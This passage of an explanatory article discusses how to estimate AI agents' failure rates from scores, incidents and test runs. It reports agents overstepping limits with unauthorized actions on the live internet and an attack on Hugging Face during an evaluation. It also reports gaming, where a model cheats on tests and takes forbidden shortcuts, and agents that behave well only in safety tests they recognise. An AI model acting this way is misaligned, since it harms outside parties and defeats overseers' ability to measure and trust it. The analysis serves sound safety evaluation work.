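The safety scores are the share of tasks without a violation and one minus the average severity of the violations, with weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Averaging severity is a poor method because a rare catastrophe barely changes the result. An agent that commits 100 low-severity violations gets 0.75 on the second score, and it would get 0.7425 if one of them were a catastrophe. The weights differ by at most a factor of four, while aviation's limits for minor and catastrophic failures differ by a factor of a million. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey, notes that the severity of agents' failures is often heavy-tailed, with mostly harmless failures and a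 few catastrophic ones. A separate count for each level of severity would show more. The survey also recommends judging everything the agent did, because a correct final result can hide a harmful step.

### Counting harmful actions

In 2026, agents from several developers took unauthorized actions, including some against outside organizations. Estimating a failure rate from such incidents also requires a measure of exposure, such as the total number of agent runs or hours of operation.

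In one set of tests reported by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. That is 8%, but with so few runs the true rate under those conditions could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. On GDPx, a set of long tasks that the research firm SemiAnalysis published in November 2026, agents broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials, or 98%, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*.

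The two rates are so different because one includes any broken rule of an exercise, while the other includes only acting on the live internet without permission. Neither rate measures failures in ordinary use, since the testers chose situations in which they expected to learn something.

Failure rates are also hard to estimate when agents communicate with each other. In the best-known incident, METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. That is 58% of the agents, but they were exchanging messages, so these were not 700 independent failures. For estimating a rate, the attack is closer to one failure in one evaluation. Estimating how often such evaluations go wrong would also require counting those that ended without an attack.

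For most other incidents, developers have described what happened without publishing the exposure, such as the number of comparable runs. Three unauthorized break-ins would be a rate of 3 in 1,000 if there were 1,000 comparable runs, but 3 in a million if there were a million. Any unnoticed incidents would make the true rate higher.

The number of hours agents work is also growing fast. According to iXBT's article, OpenAI's agents went from 0.5 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day to 5.7. To keep the number of harmful actions per researcher the same, the rate of harmful actions per hour would have to fall by a factor of about 11. OpenAI now proposes that AI laboratories track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development. If they also published agent-hours and incidents, outsiders could calculate a failure rate.

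### New versions, identical copies and tests that agents recognize

An aircraft pump's design stays the same for decades, so its service record keeps growing. Developers replace AI models within months, and after each replacement it is unclear how much of the old record still applies. The instructions and tools around a model also change, sometimes while the model stays the same.

Evaluators are struggling to keep up with new models. METR says that measuring a model's time horizon takes at least one to two weeks, and its page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models it has not measured. METR (2026) used five tasks to judge whether Claude Opus 5.5 could greatly speed up AI research. A few hard tasks may be suitable for that purpose, but they provide little evidence of reliability. Even five successes in five tries would allow a failure rate of up to 45% at 95% confidence.

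Heavy use partly makes up for the short time before each model is replaced. If each of a thousand researchers has agents that together do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per day, the agents run for about 46,000 hours daily. By the rule of three, one week without a harmful action would show that the rate of harmful actions is below about 10⁻⁵ per hour. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁷ would take almost two years without one, and the developer would probably have replaced the model several times by then. The calculation also assumes that somebody would notice every harmful action.

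It also assumes that the hours are independent. But copies of one model share the same weaknesses, so one confusing input, or one message passed between agents, can make thousands of them fail at once. A week of work by a thousand copies on similar tasks may therefore provide little more information than a week by a few.

The hardest assumption to defend is that agents behave in a test as they do in service, because an agent, unlike a pump, can respond to the purpose of the test. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup. The model exploited faults in the tests or used forbidden shortcuts to get a better score. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated those runs. METR also thinks the instructions given to the agent can affect how often it cheats,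 so the cheating rate would depend on the test as well as the model.

Differences between tests and ordinary work can bias a failure rate in either direction. An agent that cheats on a test to raise its score may have no reason to cheat in ordinary work, in which case the test rate would be too high. An agent that recognizes safety tests and behaves well only during them would pass any number of them. After 3,000 such runs without a failure, the rule of three would give an upper limit of one failure in 1,000, but that limit would apply only to tests the agent recognizes.
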